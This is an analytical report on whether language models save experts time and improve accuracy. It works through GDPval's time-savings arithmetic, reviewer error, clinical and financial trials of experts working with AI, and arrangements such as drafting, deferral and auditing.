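By their own estimates, the professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task (*H*). GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes (*M*), and experts needed an average of 109 minutes to review its work (*R*). Not counting review, GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional (404 / 4.5).

Patwardhan and colleagues then suppose that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability *w*, the average time is

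one try = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

For GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. The professional would need 404 minutes alone, so she saves 44 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast.

She could also keep asking for new answers until one passes. At a 39% success rate she would need 1/0.39 tries on average, or about 2.6, and each try costs her the model's time plus a review:

repeated tries = (*M* + *R*)/*w* = 113.5/0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

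That makes her 1.39 times as fast. The table gives the results for the four OpenAI models in the calculation. A figure below 1 means that using the model took longer than working alone.

| Model | Win rate | Raw speed gain | With one try | With repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
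| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Faster models saved less time. GPT-4o was more than three times as fast as GPT-5, but a professional who kept asking it until she got a good answer would have reviewed eight answers on average and spent nearly 15 hours on a task she could do herself in under seven.

The same formulas apply to cost. At median wages for each occupation, the professional's work costs $361 on average and the review $86, while GPT-5's answer costs less than a dollar. The raw cost saving is 474-fold, but under the formulas it falls to 1.18-fold with one try and 1.63-fold with repeated tries.

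### The break-even win rate and the ceiling

Trying the model once saves time on average if *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* is less than *H*, which simplifies to

*w* > (*M* + *R*)/*H*

This is the break-even win rate. With GPT-5's figures it is 113.5/404, or about 28%. The threshold is the same for repeated tries, because (*M* + *R*)/*w* is less than *H* under the same condition. A professional should try the model only if its win rate is above the threshold. She should then keep trying after a failure, as long as each new try is as likely to succeed as the last.

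Now suppose the model always wins. The professional never has to redo anything, but she doesn't know that in advance, so she still reviews every answer. Her time is *M* + *R*, and the most she can gain is

*H*/(*M* + *R*) = 404/113.5 ≈ 3.6

The one-try gain would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14 if GPT-5 had answered instantly, but to 1.32 if reviewers had checked the work just as carefully in half the time. A company that wants to save its experts' time should therefore probably ask the model for work that is easier to check, for example with the source beside each figure, before it pays for a faster model.

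### The calculation with newer win rates

The next table repeats the calculation with the newer win rates and leaves the three times unchanged.

| Win rate | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| 74% (best model on the ICLR poster) | 1.85× | 2.63× |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 2.32× | 3.02× |
| 100% | 3.56× | 3.56× |

GPT-5 saved a professional 44 minutes per task with one try, and GPT-5.5 would save her nearly four hours. The newest models probably win even more often, but a perfect model would raise the figure in the last column only from 3.0 to 3.6.

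Newer models may also take longer than 4.5 minutes. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Those tasks differ from GDPval's, but if a model with GPT-5.5's win rate took 40 minutes on GDPval, the one-try gain would fall from 2.3 to 1.9. The extra time matters to a client who is waiting for the work, but much less to a professional who does something else in the meantime, because *M* then doesn't count towards her working time.

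### How much depends on the assumptions

The 404 minutes are an average of estimates, and the median estimate is five hours. For a task of that length with the same review time, the break-even win rate rises to 38%, and GPT-5 saves almost no time (a speed-up of 1.01 times). A win rate of 84.9% is well above break-even and would still save time.

The 109-minute figure could be too high or too low. Graders compared the model's work with a professional's, so someone who only has to read the model's draft may finish sooner. But the graders didn't have to sign the work or send it to a client, and someone who does might check it more carefully.

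Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time for two steps, which would change the gains in opposite directions. The first is a review of the professional's own work, which a supervisor would often check. If that review also took 109 minutes, GPT-5's one-try gain would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. The second is writing the request. GDPval's requests contain the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length. In Buildrix, the engineers needed a median of 65 minutes to make their requests clear enough. Adding 65 minutes would turn GPT-5's gain into a small loss (0.95) and reduce GPT-5.5's gain from 2.32 to 1.69, though that may be too much time to add because the Buildrix projects were larger than most GDPval tasks.

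The calculation probably counts a tie between the model and the professional as a success for the model. It uses a success rate of 39.0%, very close to the 38.8% of tasks that GPT-5 won or drew according to the news site CoinGeek. Patwardhan and colleagues, however, define the success rate, *w*, as how often graders rate the model's work better than the professional's, which would make a tie a failure. Counting ties as successes is more sensible, because a professional has no reason to redo work that is as good as her own.

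She doesn't always have to redo the task when GPT-5's answer loses, since experts rated only about 29% of its losing answers as unfit for use. If she rejected only those, she would redo about 18% of tasks instead of 61%, and GPT-5's one-try gain would be 2.2. The grocer's board might well accept a usable memo slightly worse than the strategist's, but a law firm that charges for its best work might not accept the equivalent.

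The calculation multiplies an average failure rate by an average completion time, which works only if the model fails equally often on short and long tasks. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer, so redoing the failures takes more time than the calculation suggests. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours and the other half take 11.5 hours. If the model wins 60% of the short tasks and 18% of the long ones, the average win rate is still 39% and the average task still takes about 405 minutes, but redoing the failures takes 307 minutes per task instead of 246. Trying the model once would then take 420 minutes per task in all, about 15 minutes longer than working without it.

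The formula for repeated tries assumes that a model which has just failed a task is as likely as before to succeed on the next try. At the other extreme, if GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, a second try would never help. A professional who allowed two tries before doing the work herself would then spend 429 minutes on average, compared with 333 if the tries were independent and 404 if she worked alone. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula understates the time saved, because a professional would correct her request after a failure and would review the second answer faster. Both effects are plausible, so the one-try figure is safer than the figure for repeated tries.

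Finally, in the formula, the professional throws away every rejected answer, though she could usually keep the parts that are right. If repairing a failed answer took half as long as doing the task from scratch, GPT-5's one-try gain would rise from 1.12 to 1.71, and GPT-4o would go from a loss to a gain of 1.41. Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure how long repairs take.

### When reviewers miss bad answers

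So far the reviewer has recognised every bad answer. Suppose instead that she passes a share *m* of them by mistake. She no longer redoes those tasks, so the procedure becomes faster:

one try = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *m*)*H*

The share of tasks on which she hands over a bad answer is (1 − *w*)*m*. With repeated tries this share is higher, because each new answer gives her another chance to make a mistake. For GPT-5:

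| Bad answers missed | Speed gain, one try | Bad work handed over, one try | Speed gain, repeated tries | Bad work handed over, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12× | 0% | 1.39× | 0% |
| 10% | 1.20× | 6% | 1.61× | 14% |
| 25% | 1.35× | 15% | 1.93× | 28% |

If a study measured only time, a careless reviewer would score better than a careful one. A reviewer who passes on the model's work without reading it keeps the full 90-fold gain in speed but hands over bad work on 61% of tasks. Any report of time saved therefore also needs to measure the quality of the finished work.

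If the model gets one try and the reviewer misses a quarter of its bad answers, the reviewer saves 106 minutes per task but hands over a bad answer on 15% of tasks. The saving is gone if each of those bad answers takes more than about eleven and a half hours to fix later, which is less than twice the time the task would have taken without the model. Fixing a memo that a board has already acted on could easily take longer.

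Rare disasters can do far more damage than that, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves them out. Going by the severity ratings, at most about 2% of GPT-5's answers were catastrophic. If reviewers also missed a quarter of these, one would get through in about every 200 tasks, over which the total saving is about 350 hours. A single wrong diagnosis or fraudulent recommendation could cost a hospital or a bank much more than 350 hours of an expert's time is worth. However, the calculation also assumes that professionals working alone never hand over bad work, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

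Reviewers' mistakes matter less when the model's win rate is higher. If the win rate is 84.9% and the model gets one try at each task, a reviewer who misses a quarter of bad answers hands over bad work on about 4% of tasks. This assumes she stays just as alert when most of what she reads is good, which is doubtful.

### Measured savings

GDPval calculated its savings without timing professionals as they did the tasks with a model's help. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) timed people at work. It studied a tool at a British fund manager that invests in young companies and receives more applications than its analysts can read closely. A language model reads the founders' presentation, company records and web pages, and writes a report with scores and numbered sources. An analyst then checks and corrects the report.

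Two analysts each assessed the same 20 applications, ten by hand and ten with the tool. For each application, one analyst worked by hand and the other used the tool.

| Average per application | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Analyst working by hand | 44.7 |
| Analyst using the tool | 18.9 |
| Of which verifying and correcting | 9.5 |
| Tool running without an analyst | 6.1 |

The analysts were 2.4 times as fast with the tool. The 95% confidence interval for the saving is 23 to 29 minutes, so the saving is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only two analysts at one firm, it is hard to know how much time other people would save.

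Fourteen of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. If the analysts had followed GDPval's procedure and started again whenever a report had a fault, they would have spent as much as 50 minutes per application (18.9 + 0.7 × 44.7) and lost time. They saved time by repairing the reports instead, and 12 of the 29 corrections only toned down a claim that went further than its source.

The study doesn't show whether the quicker assessments were as good, because Tang and colleagues did not compare the conclusions that analysts reached with and without the tool. The same two analysts looked for faults in the reports, and two of the paper's four authors work for the fund manager. Two unsupported statements remained after correction. The analysts also found nine important issues missing from the reports, but only six of the corrections added missing issues, so some may never have reached the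 final assessments. A missed problem in a start-up could lose the fund far more money than 26 minutes of an analyst's time is worth.

Studies of programmers have larger samples, although much of programmers' work is not expert judgement in this report's sense. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is better evidence on quality than the fund manager's study offers, because reversals are events rather than opinions. The measure is still coarse, since poor code can stay in use for years. An unchanged share of twice as many changes also means twice as many reversals.

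The gain can also shrink after the review. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Checking may explain part of the gap between coding activity and releases, as may testing, decisions about what to release, and code that nobody needed.

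Business usage is more indirect evidence of whether a better GDPval score helps at work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 19 types of business department. The more GPT-5.6 had improved on a department type's work in GDPval, the faster its use of OpenAI's strongest models tended to grow. But the correlation was only 0.34, which could easily arise by chance with 19 department types. Even a stronger correlation would not have shown that businesses saved the time predicted from GDPval, because people also choose models for reasons other than saving time.

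## Should the model assist the expert, take some cases or replace the expert?

When a model is faster than experts but less accurate, researchers often recommend using the two together. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a typical case, in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from published studies. The same job would take one person an estimated 6,500 hours or more. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the type of data. A partnership may be the right choice, but figures like these can't establish that.

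### The step that head-to-head studies can't support

Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The model is faster than the expert.
2. The expert is more accurate than the model.
3. An expert who uses the model will keep most of her accuracy and gain most of its speed.
4. So the expert should use the model.

A head-to-head comparison can establish the first two steps but provides no evidence for the third, because nobody in the study works with the model. The speed in step 1 is for a model whose work nobody checks. By GDPval's figures, checking and redoing the work used up most of the time GPT-5 saved. The accuracy in step 2 is for an expert who works through the whole case herself. If she starts from the model's draft, she may overlook things she would have noticed on her own.

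Even if a model is faster and more accurate than the experts, it should not necessarily replace them, because an expert and a model together might do better than either alone. This is called complementarity. To test for it, a researcher has to score the expert's answers, the model's answers and the answers the expert gives with the model's help, all on the same cases.

### What complementarity requires

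Suppose a credit analyst and a model each predict whether 100 of the grocer's suppliers will still be solvent in a year.

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 78 | 12 |
| Model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The model is right about 90 suppliers and the analyst about 85. Someone who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right about 97.

The analyst and the model can score above 90 together only if they make different mistakes. If the model were right about every supplier the analyst got right, plus five more, always choosing the better of their two answers would still give only 90. If they were never wrong about the same supplier, it would give 100. A study that reports only the averages of 90 and 85 therefore doesn't show whether the analyst could add ten points or none. Researchers could settle this by publishing the results case by case, which would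 take almost no extra work.

Someone also has to be able to tell whose answer to take. Suppose the analyst sees the model's prediction before she decides. When the model alone is right, she takes its side half the time. When it alone is wrong, she keeps to her own answer 70% of the time. The number of correct predictions is then

78 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.7 × 7 = 88.9

The model has raised the analyst's score by almost four points, but the grocer would have got slightly better results from the model alone. Her judgement and the model's differ on 19 suppliers. She settles 57% of these disagreements correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin and 63% for always accepting the model's answer. To beat the model while still rejecting its answer in 70% of the disagreements where it is wrong, she would have to accept its answer in at least 60% of those where it is right.

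People usually recommend a partnership when the expert is more accurate than the model. Swapping the 12 and the 7 gives an example of this, with the analyst scoring 90 alone and the model 85. If she treats the model's advice as before, she gets 78 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.7 × 12 = 89.9, which is no better than working alone, so any benefit would have to come from saving time.

### Experiments on people working with AI

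*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI, not language models. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. On average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

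The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). One research team had used AI with the same accuracy on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

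Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Nobody had tested that explanation, but the pattern gave some support to the third step of the reasoning, since a model helped people who were better at the task than it was.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), and people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The shortfall shrank to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. This time, working with AI raised people's performance by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. It is therefore unclear whether the 2024 finding that a weaker system helps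 stronger people holds for newer AI.

These averages are hard to apply to a particular job because they mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and because the experiments' results varied enormously. Comparing a team with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to the team, because whichever side was lucky in a small experiment is more likely to be picked as the better one. This luck probably explains some of the shortfall but is unlikely to explain all of it.

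Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that a tool helps people, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone.

*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is promising but tentative, because the paper examined many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding does fit the arithmetic of the solvency example. If the analyst and the model each do the part they are better at, nobody has to settle disagreements.

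Another possibility is to teach people when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and concluded that combining feedback on outcomes with explanations from the AI could help teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. A radiologist can learn within weeks whether a scan confirmed her reading, but the grocer's analyst would wait a year to learn whether she was right to overrule the model.

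### Physicians with GPT-4

Two randomised trials by overlapping teams tested whether physicians do better with GPT-4, a model from 2023. In both, physicians had an hour to work through written cases and could use ordinary references such as web search. Half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers against a checklist without knowing which group each answer came from.

| | Diagnosis | Deciding what to do next |
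|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 |
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Time per case without GPT-4 | 565 seconds | 690 seconds |
| Time per case with GPT-4 | 519 seconds | 802 seconds |

(The diagnosis figures are medians and the others are averages.)

The diagnosis trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found no significant difference in score or time between physicians who used GPT-4 and those who did not. The confidence interval for the difference in score ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, which rules out a large benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than the physicians without it, while the physicians who used it scored only 2 points higher. GPT-4's lead is uncertain because it answered just six cases, three times each, and the confidence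 interval for the lead runs from 2 to 30 points.

Poor prompting by the physicians may explain part of the gap, since many of them had little experience with such tools, while the researchers had refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or rejected correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

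The other trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost the opposite. GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points after adjustment, to about the level of GPT-4 alone, but physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case than those who didn't. Goh and colleagues suggest that using the model made physicians stop and consider the patient's circumstances. They also acknowledge that physicians who used GPT-4 may have scored higher simply by writing more, because the checklist gave marks for right answers and took none away for wrong ones.

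A hospital that wanted only a high score on these cases could get it from GPT-4 alone, without using 13 minutes of a physician's time. Physicians who used the model matched its score but worked more slowly than colleagues without it, although people usually hope such a partnership will save time.

### Later trials

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how clinicians and GPT-4 work together. Clinicians and a specially instructed GPT-4 each analysed cases from the diagnosis trial. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that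 saw its analysis.

These clinicians made up most of the model's 12-point lead, whereas those in the earlier trial made up almost none of it. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the new procedure, because GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but practice may also have helped, since 39% of their clinicians used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The clinicians did not outscore the model in either arrangement.

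In the ALLIANCE trial, a language model called Prof. Valmed saved physicians time but did not improve their diagnostic accuracy. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted the results in September 2026. European regulators have cleared Prof. Valmed for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) also reports how the physicians performed before they looked anything up.

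| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among their top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The physicians saved 112 seconds per case, a 54% reduction. Both groups improved by about the same amount, and neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. But with roughly 120 answers in each group, the margin of error is at least 12 points, so the software could have made physicians noticeably more or less accurate without the trial detecting it. Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, the score a system would get by always solving one of the three cases and always missing the other two. Three cases are too few to show its general accuracy. Also, only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology.

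Physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used Prof. Valmed. Before using it, they were 39% confident on average and right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. Physicians using ordinary resources were also overconfident. A physician who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it, and that would matter more than the 112 seconds saved.

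In other trials, the effects on both time and accuracy varied. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found that medical students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without it and the model alone, but took 505 seconds per case instead of 287. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, combined three studies that measured time and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about 4 minutes saved to 5 minutes lost. A hospital can't assume that a model will save its doctors time, even if the model answers in seconds.

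### Four ways to divide the work

An employer can combine an expert and a model in several ways, which differ greatly in time and accuracy. Suppose again that the model assesses 90 of 100 suppliers correctly and the analyst 85. She needs an hour to assess a supplier herself, 20 minutes to check the model's assessment, and 10 minutes to weigh a second opinion against her own. Whenever she has both answers, she chooses between them as in the first example.

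Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the model and the rest to an expert. Here, the analyst gets the 20 suppliers for which the model's confidence is lowest. The model would have been right about 13 of these, and the analyst is right about 15.

| Arrangement | Analyst's hours | Right, out of 100 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst works alone | 100 | 85 | She makes her usual mistakes |
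| Model drafts, analyst checks | 33 | 89 | She approves a convincing mistake |
| Model decides 80, defers 20 | 20 | 92 | The model is sure and wrong, and nobody looks |
| Analyst commits first, model gives a second opinion | 117 | 89 | She gives up a right answer, or the model repeats her wrong one |
| Model decides all, analyst audits 5 | 5 | 90 | The same mistake recurs until an audit finds it |

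With these invented figures, deferral takes less of the analyst's time and gives better results than anything except auditing. The choice between those two depends on whether two more correct predictions are worth 15 hours. Deferral's advantage depends on the analyst doing better than the model on the cases she receives. If she were right about only 11 of the 20, the total would fall to 88, and the grocer would do better to let the model decide every case.

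#### The model drafts and the expert checks

GDPval's calculation of time saved uses this arrangement, which fails when a draft is wrong but persuasive. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people who were not security analysts looked for fraudulent emails or signs of network intrusion. They did better with a language model's help, but they accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right.

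Asking the model to justify an answer may not help, because it can justify a wrong answer too. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public an AI system's predictions about people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. GPT-4 explained how each fact about the person might support the prediction. These explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate. The researchers had told GPT-4 to support every prediction, and the system was wrong about 24% of incomes and 38% of defendants. People's decisions did improve when an algorithm chose which explanations to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted.

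The format of the advice matters for experts as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians reading medical images did better overall with a model's advice, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a significant gain by itself.

Omissions are harder to catch than errors. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found that when models extract data from papers, what they report is mostly right, but they leave out key information. An expert can check a reported figure against the paper in a minute, but to find a missing one she has to read the paper, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

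#### The model defers some cases

The clearest estimates of how much work deferral can save come from breast screening, where the AI reads images and is not a language model. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority show no cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated as high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

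Missing 2.7% of cancers means missing 27 in every thousand, and a health service would have to decide whether the radiologists could do enough good with the time they saved to justify that. The 2.7% doesn't count any cancers that the radiologists overlooked but the AI would have flagged, so the net loss could be smaller. Moshina and colleagues calculated these results from past examinations rather than a trial, and radiologists might read differently if they knew that a computer had already marked every examination in front of them as suspicious.

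Language models can sort cases too. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, a model helped pick out reports of randomised trials of targeted cancer treatments. People had to label about 80% fewer articles by hand, and the combined process had an F1 score of 0.96. Deciding whether an article reports such a trial takes less judgement than most tasks in this field, so the reduction in manual work would probably be smaller on harder tasks.

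Having a model pass its uncertain cases to an expert works only if its confidence tracks its accuracy, as it did for the decision model JEV in the medical question test by Freyer and colleagues. Suppose an expert took over the 396 questions on which JEV was less than 90% confident, and got 85% of them right instead of JEV's 66%. Overall accuracy would rise from 88% to 94%, and she would see less than a third of the questions. But these questions may be hard for her as well. An expert who averages 85% on all questions could easily score 70% on these, which would raise overall accuracy by only about one point.

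Nobody would check the roughly 15 questions that JEV got wrong with high confidence. An employer can reduce that risk by deciding which cases go to the expert based on how serious a mistake would be, as well as how sure the model is. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak propose something similar for data extraction, with three levels of automation matched to the complexity and risk of each type of data.

#### The expert commits first

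An analyst can't anchor on the model's answer if she writes down her own first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who did this then improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases, made them worse in 12 and left them unchanged in 83. So the second opinion helped in about four times as many cases as it hurt.

The model, however, could anchor on the clinician's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases where the clinician had answered first and 29 where GPT-4 had. GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the clinician-first cases and 3% of the GPT-4-first cases. A second opinion that copies the first adds little, because it repeats the same mistakes. The software should therefore produce its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

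Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model is more persuasive when it goes first. This helped because GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians. With a weaker model, the same persuasiveness would probably have lowered their scores. Having experts commit to an answer before seeing the model's is therefore more useful for guarding against a bad model than for benefiting from a good one. It also saves no work, since the expert still has to assess every case.

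#### The model works alone and an expert audits it

*AutoAnalysis* is an example of this arrangement. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the results. They screened more than 15,000 records, which would have taken people months. The researchers and a model from another company each checked samples of 30 papers at every stage. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% of those made after reading the full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers.

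If an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). For 30 papers, that is 10%. To show that a model makes catastrophic mistakes in fewer than one case in 1,000, experts would have to audit about 3,000 cases and find no such mistakes. This would take 5,450 hours if each review took 109 minutes, as in GDPval. Small audits can monitor a model's average quality, but audits are a poor way to rule out rare catastrophic mistakes, and they usually find a mistake after someone has acted on it.

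### What happens to the expert's skill

All four arrangements need an expert who can recognise a wrong answer. She learned to do that by working through cases herself, which she would do less often under most of these arrangements. If she loses the skill, the checks and audits will get worse without anyone noticing, because they rely on her to catch errors.

This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence on how fast experts who use language models get out of practice. *AutoAnalysis* doesn't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill in the long term. Tariq and colleagues found that people who had worked with a model's help did better when they later worked alone, which suggests the opposite effect. But these were beginners who each handled only a few examples in one sitting, so even if a model helps beginners learn, experts who use one may still get out of practice.

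An employer can test whether experts are getting worse by giving each one a few randomly chosen cases a month to do without the model and tracking their scores. Comparing the experts' answers with the model's would also audit the model.

### The arguments over replacement

McCullum and colleagues surveyed medical comparisons of models and experts. They argue that replacing experts entirely could harm patients and that the largest gains will come from people and models working together. They note that developers train most models in English, so local experts may have to supply knowledge of other places and health systems. They also want hospitals to test language models as strictly as other medical devices, in randomised trials that check whether a model works equally well for all patient groups and makes clear when its answers are uncertain.

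Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, make a similar case for AI research in general. They call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together, and argue that current tests steer developers towards systems that replace people. If the only published score is for the model working alone, a developer has little reason to make its answers easy to check. This is a good reason to test teams, whatever the results.

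The trials so far support only part of the case for teams. People usually do better with a model than without one, but McCullum and colleagues' claim about the largest gains holds only if teams also do better than the model alone, and on average they haven't. A centaur evaluation that left out the model's own score would hide this. In the management trial, it would have shown that physicians gained 6.5 points with GPT-4, but not that GPT-4 did as well by itself.

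The case for replacement is strongest when a model is more accurate than the experts and they can't tell when it is wrong. When such an expert overrules the model, she is more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. Her review also takes time, and the answer may arrive too late. As models improve, more tasks will probably meet these conditions. The trials with GPT-4 almost certainly understate how well current models would do alone, and it is much less clear that physicians have become better at judging when a model is wrong.

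But a high score on written cases doesn't show that a model can do the whole job. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in each case, so GPT-4's 92% depended on experts' work. The grocer's model can also assess a supplier only from its file. If the analyst has heard that the supplier's largest customer is about to leave, she has a good reason to overrule the model, but a test based on files wouldn't include it. Her employer could let her overrule the model only when she can give such a reason, and then check whether those decisions turn out better than the model's.

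Accountability is a separate question from accuracy. *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer*, a review of medical studies, argues that models cannot fully replace professionals and that someone has to decide who is responsible for a model's mistakes. It suggests starting with low-risk work such as assigning registration codes and extracting information from records. Where the law requires a qualified person to decide, the useful comparison is between that person working with the model and working without it.

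But requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that the analyst checks the work. If she has 100 assessments to approve by Friday and signs them all unread, the grocer still gets the model's 90 right answers and ten wrong ones, with the analyst to blame for the errors. For her review to improve on the model's results, the grocer has to give her time to investigate the assessments and the authority to reject them.
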